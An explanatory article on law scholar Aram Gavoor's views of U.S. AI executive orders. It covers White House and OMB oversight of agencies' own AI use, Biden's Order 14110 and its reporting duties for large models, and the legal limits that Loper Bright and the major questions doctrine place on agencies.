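# Aram Gavoor on AI executive orders and the administrative law of AI

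## Who Aram Gavoor is and the law his arguments rest on

Aram Gavoor is an American scholar of administrative law, the law that governs what government agencies may do and how courts enforce those limits. He is associate dean for academic affairs at George Washington University Law School (GW Law) in Washington, D.C. Since 2021 he has written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly about who in the federal government has the legal power to set rules for it and how long those rules last.

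Presidents, rather than Congress, have made most federal AI policy. In an interview on the law and national security podcast *Lawfare Daily* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024), Gavoor said that no federal statute directly regulated AI. Congress had funded AI work and required some training, he said, but policy had come from the executive branch under Obama, Trump and Biden. Much of it took the form of executive orders, which a later president can revoke.

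### Career

Gavoor came to the subject as a government lawyer. According to the biography on GW Law's *Lawfare Daily* page, he was Senior Counsel for National Security in the Justice Department's Civil Division, which defends the government in civil suits. The biography also lists him as Counselor to the Administrator, the third-ranking position at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews agencies' draft regulations. He spent more than a decade at the Justice Department, according to his author's note in *A tale of two AI futures*, a 2023 op-ed in The Hill.

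In 2021, Gavoor proposed giving OIRA, where he has held a post, a share in overseeing the government's own AI. It is unclear whether he had already worked there when he made the proposal, because GW Law's biography gives no dates for the post and the proposal's author's note names only his teaching position. If he had, he would have known what the office can do, but he may also have been inclined to favor it.

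He has taught at GW Law since 2008, part-time until 2017 and then for two years as a visiting professor. GW Law appointed him associate dean in late 2021, according to the Armenian Assembly of America's *Assembly's Aram Gavoor Appointed GW Law School's Associate Dean for Academic Affairs* (2021). He also founded and directs the school's Administrative Law, Issues and Appeals Clinic, where students work on appellate cases. In 2024 he and his colleague Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar, led the part of a federal AI training series that dealt with buying AI, as GW Law (2024) reported in its magazine.

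Outside AI, Gavoor's biography gives prominence to the U.S. Supreme Court's citation of his work in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), a case about whether the 2020 census could ask people if they were citizens. Judging from a follow-up article by Gavoor and Platt (2020), the cited work appears to have concerned administrative records. An administrative record is the file of material that an agency had before it when it made a decision. A court reviewing the decision normally looks only at that file, so its contents can decide the case. In the census case, the trial judge had ordered the government to add to the record. The justices thought the order premature but justified in hindsight, according to *The Future of Administrative Records after Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Federalist Society's notice for an event at which Gavoor spoke.

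### What he has published and said on AI

His main statements on AI are few enough to list.

- July 2021: Gavoor and Teperdjian (2021), in *A Structural Solution to Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias in Administrative Agencies*, propose that OIRA and the White House science office (OSTP) take charge of the AI that agencies use.
- 2023: in the op-ed for The Hill, written after two Senate hearings on AI held on May 16, he argues for a new agency that Congress would have to reauthorize regularly.
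- November 2023: the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) carries his criticisms of Biden's AI order, nine days after Biden signed it.
- October 2024: he discusses Biden's national security memorandum on AI with Frazier and colleagues.
- January 2025: in *Lawfare Daily* (2025), by Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, he discusses President Trump's revocation of the Biden order, four days after it happened.
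- During Trump's second term: the Federalist Society's *Tech Roundup Episode 26*, an undated podcast, covers White House AI policy and government purchasing.
- March 2026: Dempsey (2026), in *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a GW Law feature, quotes him on research into whether the AI industry can regulate itself.

Only the 2021 essay is legal scholarship with footnotes. The interviews are first reactions. Gavoor spoke about the national security memorandum the day after its release and said he had read the documents once. His remarks there are good evidence of how an experienced government lawyer reads a new directive, but weaker evidence of a settled legal position, and they leave most of the underlying law unexplained.

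### Where an executive order gets its force

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. Its force comes from a power given to the president by the Constitution or by Congress through a statute. Presidents usually cite both sources in an order's first line. In *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Order 14110), the AI order he signed on October 30, 2023, Biden relied on the authority vested in the president by "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America".

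The president's authority over executive departments comes mainly from the Constitution. The president appoints the people who run them and can dismiss them, so an order to the Secretary of Commerce is an instruction from a superior. But a president cannot order an agency to violate a statute or to use a power that Congress never gave it. Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission have traditionally been less subject to presidential control, because Congress gave their commissioners some protection from it. Their independence is now less certain. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in mid-2026 that a court decision had shaken up these agencies.

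A private company does not work for the president, so an executive order can impose duties on it only where a statute allows that. The clearest recent example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). In 2025 Trump issued orders placing tariffs on imports from all U.S. trading partners, citing the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president "regulate … importation" after declaring an emergency. The government conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime, so the tariffs depended entirely on that statute. On February 20, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

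Gavoor told Frazier and colleagues in January 2025 that he viewed Biden's AI policies as "executive order based regulation". The phrase fairly describes their practical effect but is a little loose legally, because an order of this kind instructs agencies. It reaches AI developers when an agency acts on it under a statute, or when the government changes the terms on which it buys their products.

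### How an agency makes a rule

An agency that wants to bind the public usually has to issue a regulation, or rule, by following the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The agency first publishes a proposal and names the statute that authorizes the rule. Anyone may then send written comments. The agency has to consider them, respond to the significant ones and publish a final rule with an explanation, usually at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. The APA exempts some documents from these steps, including policy statements and an agency's explanations of how it reads existing law.

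OIRA reviews significant rules twice, first as proposals and then in final form. Gavoor and Teperdjian cite 500 to 700 such reviews a year since 1994. Congress created the office in 1980, and an executive order by President Reagan gave it the job of reviewing the substance of regulations the following year. That review is now the main White House check on agency rules.

A final rule has the force of law, and an agency that wants to repeal it must normally go through notice and comment again. A president can issue an executive order without that process, and a successor can revoke it the same way. The president is also not an "agency" under the APA, so people who object to an order often have to wait and sue over what an agency does to carry it out.

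When they do sue, one of their main arguments will be that the agency acted arbitrarily. The APA tells courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Judges ask whether the agency looked at the relevant evidence, considered the important aspects of the problem and gave an explanation that connects the facts to the decision. They are not supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice. The same test applies when an agency repeals a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied it to the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, and found that the agency had not adequately explained its decision.

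In the census case, the Court applied a related requirement, that an agency give its real reason for a decision. The Secretary of Commerce said he wanted the citizenship question because the Justice Department had asked for data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But according to Justia's summary of *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), he had begun working to restore the question a week into his tenure, with no sign of interest in voting rights, and his staff had looked for another agency to request it. The record gave the Court the evidence it needed to conclude that the stated reason did not adequately explain the decision.

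### Who reads the statute, and how clearly it must speak

An agency that explains its decision well can still lose in court if the statute never gave it the power it used. Statutes are often vague about this, and for forty years courts settled many such disputes with Chevron deference, named after *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, the court followed what Congress had said. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable, even if the judges thought another reading was better.

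The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts must now use their own judgment to find the best reading of a statute, and they may give weight to an agency's view only as far as its reasoning persuades them. The decision is about what statutes mean. Courts still review an agency's technical findings under the more forgiving arbitrary-and-capricious standard, and Congress can still write a statute that openly leaves a question to an agency's discretion. The New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* therefore stretches the decision too far when it warns that judges without technical training will now decide whether agencies have justified complicated AI rules persuasively enough.

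Both of Gavoor's 2023 pieces came out before the Court decided *Loper Bright* and treat the end of *Chevron* as a possibility. The op-ed in The Hill concluded that any new AI regulator would need "express delegations of authority" from Congress. This was sound advice, though it didn't take much foresight, because the Court had agreed to hear *Loper Bright* earlier that month.

The major questions doctrine is a separate rule, though lawyers often mention the two together. It requires an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance to point to clear authorization from Congress, not just a plausible reading of a statute. The Court adopted the doctrine by name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), where it refused to read a seldom-used part of the Clean Air Act as permission to move the country's electricity generation away from coal. Judges are even more skeptical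 when the claimed power is new, on the theory that Congress would not have granted such a large power in an old statute without anyone noticing.

The tariff dispute, over whether the power to "regulate … importation" includes the power to tax imports, shows how the two rules differ. Under *Loper Bright*, a court decides that question and owes the government's reading no deference merely because it is reasonable. The major questions doctrine concerns how clear the words must be before the court may answer yes. A judge could decide, without deferring to anyone, that the phrase probably covers tariffs. Under the major questions doctrine, "probably" would not be enough, because the power is so large and Congress did not clearly grant it.

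The Supreme Court justices who struck down the tariffs disagreed about whether they needed the doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts relied on it and wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes or matters touching foreign affairs. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough, because IEEPA lists many powers but never mentions tariffs or duties, and no earlier president had found a tariff power in it. The part of the Court's opinion that a majority joined rests on that kind of reasoning.

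Ronald Levin, an administrative law scholar at Washington University, argues in The Regulatory Review that the case weakens the major questions doctrine. Roberts gave no sign that he would have decided differently without it. Barrett now describes the version she accepts as ordinary interpretation, which Levin thinks makes her support nominal at best. He is right that the decision adds no new majority holding on major questions. But it overruled nothing, and the three dissenters, Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh, had all been in the *West Virginia* majority. They voted to uphold tariffs, in an area where they thought the president's authority especially broad, and they may not be as generous to an agency that claims power over a new domestic industry under an old statute. Barrett's vote in such a case is harder to predict than it was in 2022.

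## White House oversight of the AI that agencies use themselves

In their 2021 essay, Gavoor and the lawyer Raffi Teperdjian proposed that two White House offices, OIRA and OSTP, supervise the AI that agencies use outside national security. A president can change the government's own use of AI by instructing agencies. Congress seemed unlikely to act, and they thought an executive order or a presidential memorandum would be enough.

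### The case for central oversight

Much of Gavoor and Teperdjian's evidence came from *Government by Algorithm*, a February 2020 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, an independent federal agency that recommends ways to improve how agencies work. By their account, the report found that nearly 45% of the agencies surveyed had used AI or machine learning, and its researchers rated 12% of agencies as highly sophisticated users. For 61% of the government's AI applications, public documents lacked enough detail to identify the method. The researchers warned that their sophistication ratings should be taken with "a grain of salt", partly because the documents they could find probably described older technology.

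Those figures are now out of date. The 2024 federal inventory listed more than two thousand uses of AI, according to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025). For instance, the Interior Department uses AI to detect invasive bullfrogs, and the Department of Veterans Affairs uses it to estimate veterans' risk of suicide. The inventory counts uses rather than agencies, so its total isn't directly comparable with the 45% of agencies in the older report. But because of the inventory, the public knows far more than it did in 2020 about where agencies use AI.

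Gavoor and Teperdjian worried most about discrimination. Machine-learning systems find patterns in past data, so they can reproduce past unfairness. Amazon, for example, gave up on a recruiting tool that favored men. Its engineers had removed explicit mentions of gender, but the tool still picked up on words more common in men's résumés. None of the biased systems that Gavoor and Teperdjian describe belonged to a federal agency, but they argue that similar failures in government would be more serious, because agencies operate on a huge scale and face stricter constitutional and statutory limits.

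The constitutional part of that argument is weaker than it sounds, because courts generally find a violation of equal protection only when the government discriminates on purpose, and a tool like Amazon's can discriminate without anyone intending it. Some civil-rights statutes also cover unintentional discrimination.

Their best example involves a change in the law. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that the ban on employment discrimination "because of sex" covers sexual orientation and gender identity. If an agency had trained a model on old rulings to predict which discrimination complaints would succeed, the model would have learned that complaints by gay workers often failed, and it would keep giving them low scores after *Bostock*. The agency would have to retrain it, and the new data could introduce new biases.

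A model can also change without court involvement. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission predicts fraud with a tool that learns from past referrals to its enforcement staff, and the number of referrals keeps growing. A review before launch may therefore miss problems that appear later.

All this would justify better records and repeated testing, but agencies could do both themselves. The argument for outside oversight also depends on the premise that an agency may ignore warning signs to finish a system it has already spent heavily on. Gavoor and Teperdjian offer this only as a possibility and give no example. It is plausible, since officials usually dislike reporting that an expensive project has failed, but it is the least documented step in their argument.

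### What the two offices would do

The government already had some rules for its own AI. In Order 13960, signed in December 2020, Trump set out nine principles for agencies, including that their AI be accurate, understandable, transparent and regularly monitored. He also told agencies to list their uses of AI. Gavoor and Teperdjian approved of the order but thought it lacked an institution to enforce it.

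Gavoor and Teperdjian proposed that OSTP set the technical and anti-bias standards and that OIRA make sure agencies met them. OIRA would assess each system according to its risks, using the approach of Executive Order 12866, the 1993 order that governs OIRA's review of regulations. OIRA already discloses some of the changes it gets agencies to make to draft rules, and Gavoor and Teperdjian wanted similar disclosures for AI. OIRA would need to hire data scientists, computer scientists and engineers, and OMB's legal office would need lawyers who understood AI. For OSTP, they cited a Brookings Institution suggestion that it recruit more data scientists and have them audit agencies' systems.

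They left much of the procedure open, including how risky a system would have to be before OIRA reviewed it and whether an agency could go ahead over OIRA's objection. These gaps matter because OIRA reviews only hundreds of rules a year, and a model can change every time an agency retrains it. Friedler and Selbst think OMB's technical office, the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, could not feasibly oversee thousands of AI uses. OIRA would face the same difficulty unless it limited itself to the most dangerous uses.

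### Benchmarking

The 2020 report also recommended testing AI systems through benchmarking, which Gavoor and Teperdjian call essential. In benchmarking, an agency introduces AI but still decides a random share of cases without it, then compares the results.

In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 benefit claims. It picks 1,000 at random for staff to decide alone and uses AI to help decide the other 9,000. In each group, a fifth of the applicants need an interpreter.

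| Share of claims approved (invented figures) | Staff alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who need no interpreter | 70% | 70% |
| Applicants who need an interpreter | 68% | 52% |
| All applicants | 69.6% | 66.4% |

The overall approval rate falls by only about three points, which the agency might overlook, but it falls by 16 points for applicants who need an interpreter. Because the agency assigned claims at random, the claims handled with AI are unlikely to have been so much weaker by chance.

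The comparison wouldn't show which decisions were correct. The staff may have been too generous, and they have biases of their own, so someone would still have to check a sample of the files. Benchmarking also takes staff time, but Gavoor and Teperdjian see an advantage in that, because employees who still decide cases themselves keep knowledge that an agency could lose by relying on AI.

### What OMB did

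OMB has since set up a system that overlaps with the 2021 proposal but leaves most of the reviewing to the agencies. Congress had asked for guidance in the AI in Government Act of 2020 and again in the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, where it told OMB to draw on the principles in Order 13960. OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) cited both statutes and Biden's Order 14110 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memo known as M-24-10. Her successor, Russell Vought (2025), replaced it about a year later, on April 3, 2025, with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*.

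Friedler and Selbst trace the memos back to a decade of work by civil-rights groups, researchers and government officials. The most direct source was the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that OSTP released in 2022. Order 14110 told OMB to draw on it, and some sentences about testing appear in both the blueprint and M-24-10. Friedler helped write the blueprint and contributed to the memo, so she knows the history well but has a stake in it. The matching sentences are stronger evidence than her account because anyone can check them.

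Gavoor and Teperdjian anticipated part of this arrangement, in which OSTP wrote standards and OMB made many of them binding. But they had no known role in creating it. Others were also calling for White House oversight at the time, and there is no evidence that OMB used their essay.

| | Gavoor and Teperdjian | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | OIRA and OSTP | OMB sets rules; a chief AI officer in each agency applies them | Same |
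| Inventory | Builds on the list in Order 13960 | Public list, with information on risks | Public list, updated at least yearly |
| Risk categories | OIRA weighs each system's risks | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | A single "high-impact" category |
| Testing | OSTP's standards, plus benchmarking | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, extra checks for discrimination | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring |
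| Waivers | Not discussed | Chief AI officer may grant them | Same |
| Enforcement | OIRA oversight | Comply by December 1, 2024, or stop using the system | Comply by April 3, 2026, or stop using the system |

OIRA is not in charge of any of this oversight. Friedler and Selbst report that another part of OMB, the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, led the work on the AI memos, while OIRA's privacy staff deal with privacy. OSTP has a seat on the council of chief AI officers that OMB chairs. The White House (2025) quoted officials from OSTP and the chief information officer's office when it announced the new policies.

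At least 57 agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025). Under M-25-21, these officers advise the head of the agency on AI, keep the inventory and decide how the agency will identify high-impact uses. A use is high-impact if AI is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The officers also promote AI adoption and oversee compliance with the rules. These two duties can conflict, because an officer who has spent a year encouraging colleagues to adopt a system may be reluctant to shut it down.

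The agency also does the rest of the review itself. Someone who did not work on the system must examine its impact assessment, and another official must sign to accept the risk. Vought encourages agencies to give that decision to people accountable for the AI project's results. They probably understand the system well, but they are also the most likely to have the conflict of interest that worried Gavoor and Teperdjian in 2021. Friedler and Selbst make the best case for relying on agencies anyway. They argue that health officials, for example, are better placed than OMB to judge medical AI.

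A chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allows, but OMB does not have to approve it in advance. M-25-21 also exempts small, temporary pilot programs from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone who loses benefits because of an untested system generally could not sue to enforce it.

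M-25-21 did not adopt benchmarking, so agencies don't have to keep deciding a random share of cases without high-impact AI. They do have to compare the AI's expected benefits with their existing processes.

In December 2025, OMB issued another AI memo, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to carry out Trump's order against what he called "woke AI". The memo mainly addresses ideological bias in language models, whereas Gavoor and Teperdjian wrote about discrimination against people. It does not govern agencies' rules for AI that others use. By July 2026, the White House had listed no later OMB memo with AI in its title.

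The White House now oversees both independent agencies' use of AI and their regulations. Order 13960 had excluded these agencies, but M-25-21 covers their use of AI because the statutes behind it define "agency" more broadly. In a 2019 opinion that Gavoor and Teperdjian cite, the Justice Department concluded that a president could require independent agencies to send their rules to OIRA. Trump imposed this requirement in February 2025 with Order 14215, which exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, and OMB issued interim guidance on the order that April. OIRA can therefore review an independent agency's significant draft rules about AI, but this does not give it a role in approving the AI that the agency uses.

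### Can the White House check its own AI?

The 2020 report had suggested another kind of overseer, an AI board of technologists, lawyers and agency representatives that would investigate systems and make recommendations. Each agency could have its own board, or one could cover the whole government. Gavoor and Teperdjian thought a board would be "unnecessary and superfluous" if OIRA and OSTP had enough power, because Congress and the agencies' inspectors general would also provide oversight.

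That answer is reasonable when an agency is doing something the White House doesn't want, but much less reassuring when the president supports the project. Frazier (2025) writes in *New White House AI Policies Introduce Government by AI* that in 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team set up to cut spending, used AI in sensitive settings with little apparent oversight. He cites a Reuters report that DOGE had used AI to monitor staff communications in at least one agency for criticism of the president and his agenda. Under the 2021 proposal, OIRA would have had to object to a project run by colleagues who answered to the same president.

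DOGE is an especially awkward example for the essay. Gavoor and Teperdjian cited a Brookings suggestion to place the new data scientists in the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology unit that Trump turned into DOGE in January 2025.

A separate board might not have stopped DOGE either. The board in the 2020 report could only make recommendations, and a president could abolish a board created by executive order. Congress could protect board members from dismissal, but Gavoor and Teperdjian did not expect Congress to act, and the legal value of such protection is now in doubt. So they had a good reason not to wait for a board, but they didn't show that White House oversight could replace one. The president can remove most inspectors general, and Congress may be reluctant to investigate a president of the majority's party.

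Central oversight also lets the president's view of discrimination shape the anti-bias rules. Under M-24-10, agencies had to reduce "harmful bias," protect equity, and prevent unlawful discrimination. Of these three requirements, Vought's replacement keeps only the last. It also drops the duties to notify people harmed by an AI decision and to let people opt out.

Trump then narrowed the government's view of what is unlawful by rejecting disparate impact in Order 14281. Under this theory, a neutral-looking practice can be illegal if it falls more heavily on a protected group. Friedler and Selbst consider the theory much more important for algorithms than rules against intentional discrimination, and Amazon's recruiting tool shows why. Unlike in the *Bostock* example, where a court changes the law and agencies have to adjust their systems, here the president changed the government's position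 while the statutes stayed the same.

In *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2025), Gavoor welcomed the return to policy from the end of Trump's first term, which he said did not use AI "as a mechanism to achieve other social ends". This can be consistent with the 2021 essay, though it sounds like a retreat from it, because the essay based its argument for anti-bias standards mainly on the Constitution and existing civil-rights statutes, which still apply whatever a president thinks of broader equity goals.

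### Buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies. In the same interview, Gavoor raised the risk of vendor lock-in, where the terms of a purchase make it very difficult for competitors to win the work in future. For example, an agency might be unable to move its data to another company's system. He asked whether the government would hold open competitions or negotiate with a single supplier, and whether it would reserve contracts for small businesses or give them extra credit in the selection. Even so, he thought the government would sometimes need to buy the most capable systems from the biggest companies.

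About ten weeks later, OMB addressed part of this with new purchasing rules, M-25-22, issued alongside M-25-21 (Vought, 2025, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*). According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), agencies should write clear requirements that avoid vendor lock-in. Frazier writes that they must give priority to systems that work with other companies' products and let data move between them. Neither he nor Brookings mentions any contracts reserved for small businesses. Lock-in and compatibility were already familiar concerns, and Brookings notes that Biden's purchasing memo had also tried to prevent lock-in, so there is no reason to credit Gavoor with the new rules.

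Gavoor has said very little about the memos themselves. In the January 2025 interview, he noted in passing that OMB's guidance under Order 14110 referred to a Biden order on racial equity. He has no known comments on the 2025 memos.

The purchasing rules also depend on what agencies put in their contracts. M-25-22 bars vendors from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without the agency's consent, but an OMB memo binds only agencies. Brookings points out that enforcing such a term against a company typically requires putting it into the federal purchasing regulations or the agency's own rules, and then into the contract.

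## Biden's 2023 order and how far agencies can regulate AI under old statutes

Biden needed little help from Congress to decide how federal agencies use AI. In Order 14110 he also sought information from private companies and new safeguards for their products, which required him to rely on statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. In a commentary of November 8, 2023, Gavoor questioned whether agencies could handle the work and asked how far the courts would let them go.

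### Orders to departments, requests to independent agencies

In *Unpacking the Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Rinehart counted 13 sections and nearly 100 tasks for agencies in Biden's 2023 order. Most tasks were reports, plans and guidelines. For instance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws and harmful outputs. Other parts of the order dealt with visas for AI specialists, competition, workers' interests, civil rights and privacy.

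Two older statutes let Biden reach companies more directly. He used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 Korean War law, to make developers report on their largest models. He used IEEPA, the emergency statute in the tariff case, as the basis for planned rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their computers. The tariff ruling doesn't obviously threaten the planned cloud rules, because IEEPA expressly lets the president demand records and reports about the transactions it covers.

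Biden ordered cabinet departments to act but only encouraged independent agencies to do so. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) excludes independent regulators from its definition of "agency". The Secretary of Commerce "shall require" reports, while independent regulators "are encouraged, as they deem appropriate," to consider making security guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. The order uses similar wording for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Dougall and Ostrowski (2024) overstate this in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* when they write that Biden instructed the FTC to use its rulemaking power. In his commentary, Gavoor also expected "significant action by independent agencies", but Biden had no power to order it.

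### The duty to report large models

The reporting duty applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order's definition covers models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), that are useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. Helping non-experts make biological weapons is one example and evading human control is another. Companies had to report:

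- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the finished model's parameters, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

A model's dangerous abilities are hard to judge before it is trained, so Biden set a temporary threshold based on computing power. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, though real training is less efficient and would take longer.

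The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting this information. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. In September, BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed a permanent system. Companies would file quarterly reports that included their plans for the next six months, and would answer follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that no longer met the conditions would still have to file seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

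Rinehart complained that Commerce would be regulating companies months before NIST had written the testing guidance. But Biden's order provided for that gap by requiring companies to report the results of certain tests they had already conducted. The reporting requirement did not make them run new tests in the meantime.

### Could the White House manage it?

Gavoor's commentary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center is barely two pages long and offers six objections with little evidence. Most of the objections are predictions, so some can be checked against what happened during the fourteen months the order was in force.

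Gavoor's first concern was that Biden's 2023 order covered so much policy that it would be "exceptionally difficult" to coordinate from the White House. He expected agencies to do most of the work with minimal oversight. In July 2024, the White House announced that agencies had finished every task due in the first 270 days on schedule. This was the administration's assessment of its own work, and agencies can deliver reports on time without making their policies fit together. Still, the paperwork was evidently more manageable than he had feared.

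Gavoor also worried about what he called "regulatory crossfire", in which several agencies claim authority over the same conduct. A biased hiring tool, for example, could interest the Labor Department, the FTC and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. He wrote that only the White House could "meaningfully keep competing agencies in their respective lanes". He had raised the same problem that June while moderating a Federalist Society panel, *New Voices in Administrative Law* (2023). He acknowledged there that he tended to favor OIRA's reviews, having worked at the office.

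Gavoor says that central coordination is too hard, but also that only the White House can do it. These claims are compatible if the White House's role is to settle disputes between agencies. Resolving a dispute between two agencies over one policy is a much smaller job than supervising a hundred policies, and Gavoor says that if the White House has to choose what to oversee, it should choose these conflicts. He therefore objects to the order's breadth but accepts central direction.

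OIRA had limited power to settle conflicts between agencies because, in 2023, independent agencies did not have to send it their rules. Eli Nachmany, a law clerk on Gavoor's panel, wondered whether the FTC, one of those agencies, might go further than Biden wanted. OIRA also reviews only rules, so it would not normally know in advance about an agency's investigations or lawsuits, which can cause many conflicts too.

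A company facing incompatible demands from two agencies would be good evidence for Gavoor. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had good reason to cite one when he testified against the order in 2024, but he gave no example. That April, ten enforcement agencies issued a joint statement on automated systems, in which they all promised to use their powers vigorously. The statement shows some coordination but doesn't settle which agency would defer to another if their demands conflicted.

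Gavoor's concern about expertise was easier to support. He wrote that new PhDs would generally prefer an $800,000 salary in industry, and that without more experts the government would struggle to tell whether companies were complying. He thought this made arbitrary enforcement more likely. By October 2024 he was more positive, saying in *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (Frazier, Gavoor and Patja, 2024) that the government had done "a fair bit to catch up" through industry-sponsored fellowships and the new chief AI officers. Evidence of arbitrary enforcement is harder to find. One test would be whether courts threw out penalties because the agency had misunderstood the technology, but there are no known penalties under the reporting duty. An agency short of experts may also avoid difficult cases.

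### Costs for companies, old and new

Gavoor expected the order to hit the AI industry "like a battering ram", with disclosure, testing and enforcement requirements that would slow innovation at the major companies. He thought a little of this was necessary, but he did not support his view of the rest with figures for compliance spending or an example of a model that a company had delayed or dropped because of the order. In January 2025 he told Frazier and colleagues that deregulation would move investment from compliance to innovation, but he did not estimate how much.

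The leading companies kept releasing stronger models during 2024. They might have released them sooner without the order, but "battering ram" is a strange description of a survey. Gavoor was probably thinking of the rules that agencies were supposed to write later, but the agencies ran out of time for many of those.

He also suspected that the order would protect established companies. They had helped to shape it, he wrote, while newer ones "did not have a seat at the table" and would face a higher barrier to entry. Laura Stanley, another of his panelists, had similarly argued in June 2023, when OpenAI was calling for regulation, that businesses sometimes ask for rules to hold back their competitors.

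The reporting duty fell on the companies that had been consulted, nearly the reverse of this objection, because a training run of 10²⁶ operations was far beyond an ordinary startup's budget in 2023. The threshold could have caught smaller firms as computing became cheaper, although Biden had told Commerce to keep updating it. Gavoor's point is stronger for rules with no size limit, since a large company can spread its legal costs over far more customers. Evidence for it would have to come from newcomers' costs or a fall in their number, and the order did not last long enough to produce much of either.

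### The fight over the old statutes

Gavoor's last objection was legal. He warned that the major questions doctrine and the possible end of *Chevron* deference would put a "speed limit" on agencies that used "old statutes to do new and bold things".

Critics of the order went further. Thierer told Congress that Biden had turned the DPA, a law meant to encourage production, into a way to restrain it. He quoted a letter in which twenty state attorneys general made the same complaint. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Biden Order on Artificial Intelligence Puts Too Much Faith in Regulators* predicted that courts might strike down the resulting rules, as they had Biden's student-loan forgiveness. Rinehart added that forcing companies to report on their models is compelled speech, which can raise a First Amendment problem, though he acknowledged that courts sometimes allow it in commercial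 settings. BIS did promise to keep the reports confidential.

The order's defenders pointed to the many existing laws that covered AI. Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Center for American Progress and the group Governing for Impact, made more than 80 recommendations for using existing powers over matters such as labor, housing and finance. They quoted FTC chair Lina Khan's statement that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". But they admitted not analyzing the risk of losing in court, a large omission in a report about legal authority. They also found that when the first Trump administration asked agencies to list their powers over AI, only the health department had replied in detail.

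The two sides were partly talking about different things. The critics most often attacked the order's use of the Defense Production Act, while Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues did not examine the Commerce Department's powers. Thierer expected existing consumer-protection and anti-fraud laws to be the most important tools for policing AI. The two sides disagree mainly about how much further agencies can extend old statutes.

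### Testing the reporting duty

No court ruled on the reporting duty, and Gavoor is not known to have analyzed it beyond his general warning. The hypothetical that follows, in which BIS finalized its rule and a developer sued, is therefore neither his view nor settled law.

The court would first examine the power that BIS claimed under the DPA. The act's information provision lets the president require reports from "any person", by regulation or otherwise, as may be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the act. This power "includes" gathering information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The president had delegated the power to Commerce, which delegated it to BIS.

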